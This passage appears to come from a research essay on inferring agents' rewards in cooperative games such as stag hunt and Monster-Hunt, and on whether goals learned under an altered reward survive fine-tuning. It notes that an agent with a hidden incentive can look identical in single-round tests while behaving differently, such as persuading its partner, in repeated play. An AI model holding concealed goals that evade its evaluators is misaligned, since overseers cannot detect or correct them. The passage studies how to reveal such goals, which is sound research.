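We could not distinguish these players using only a partner who hunts half the time, however much data we collected. Adding a second partner who hunts at a different rate is enough, because the log-odds are linear in q and two points determine a line. From that line we can calculate how much the player gains by joining a hunter (a − b) and how much it loses by hunting alone (d − c).

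Some of the reward stays hidden even then. A player who gets an extra 100 points whenever its partner hunts makes the same choices in a one-round game as it would without the bonus, because its own action doesn't affect the bonus. In a repeated game, it might try hard to persuade its partner to hunt. Researchers who had studied it only in single rounds would have no warning of this.

Bergerault and colleagues solve this by favouring leader policies that are expected to reveal the most about the follower. With K observations, the loss from acting on the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many observations. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. This supports varying the partner in the switching test, although the guarantee assumes that the follower responds to the leader's policy according to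 some reward, which isn't true of a policy that repeats a habit.

### What remains after fine-tuning

Unlike ordinary equilibria, policies from reward randomization come from training on different rewards. It's reasonable to suspect that, before fine-tuning, Monster-Hunt agents trained on the weights (5, 0, 5), which reward even a lone hunt, have learned different goals from agents trained on the original weights of (5, 2, −2).

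Fine-tuning adapts the selected pair to the original reward, and Tang and colleagues add that the noise in policy gradient may help the pair escape a poor solution. Fine-tuning could provide both benefits without removing everything the agents learned from the altered reward.

Fine-tuning corrects behavior only in situations the players still encounter. Suppose an altered reward has taught both players in the matrix game always to play Stag. Each player's gradient in the original game is then a − b = 1, whether the penalty for hunting alone is 10 or 10,000, because neither player ever hunts alone. If each player chose Hare once in 100 rounds, a given player would still hunt alone in only about ten of 1,000 rounds of fine-tuning.

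In Monster-Hunt, a pair that stays together would likewise seldom meet the monster separately, so the original 2-point penalty would have few chances to change how the agents behave when apart. Brown and Young's results give some reason to expect traces of the earlier reward in that behavior, since their agents kept valuing features that no longer mattered in the second stage. But those agents were alone in small mazes and trained for the same number of steps in each stage, so the effect could be weaker or stronger in RPG.

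A direct test would compare two groups of agents that have the same final reward and have both learned to hunt together through fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, one group would have trained with the reward weights (5, 0, 5), and the other with (5, 1, −5), which punish meeting the monster alone. Researchers would then freeze the policies and pair each agent with a partner that eats only apples. If the agents that started from (5, 0, 5) still approached the monster alone more often, across many seeds, the most likely explanation would be that part of their earlier goal had survived fine-tuning.
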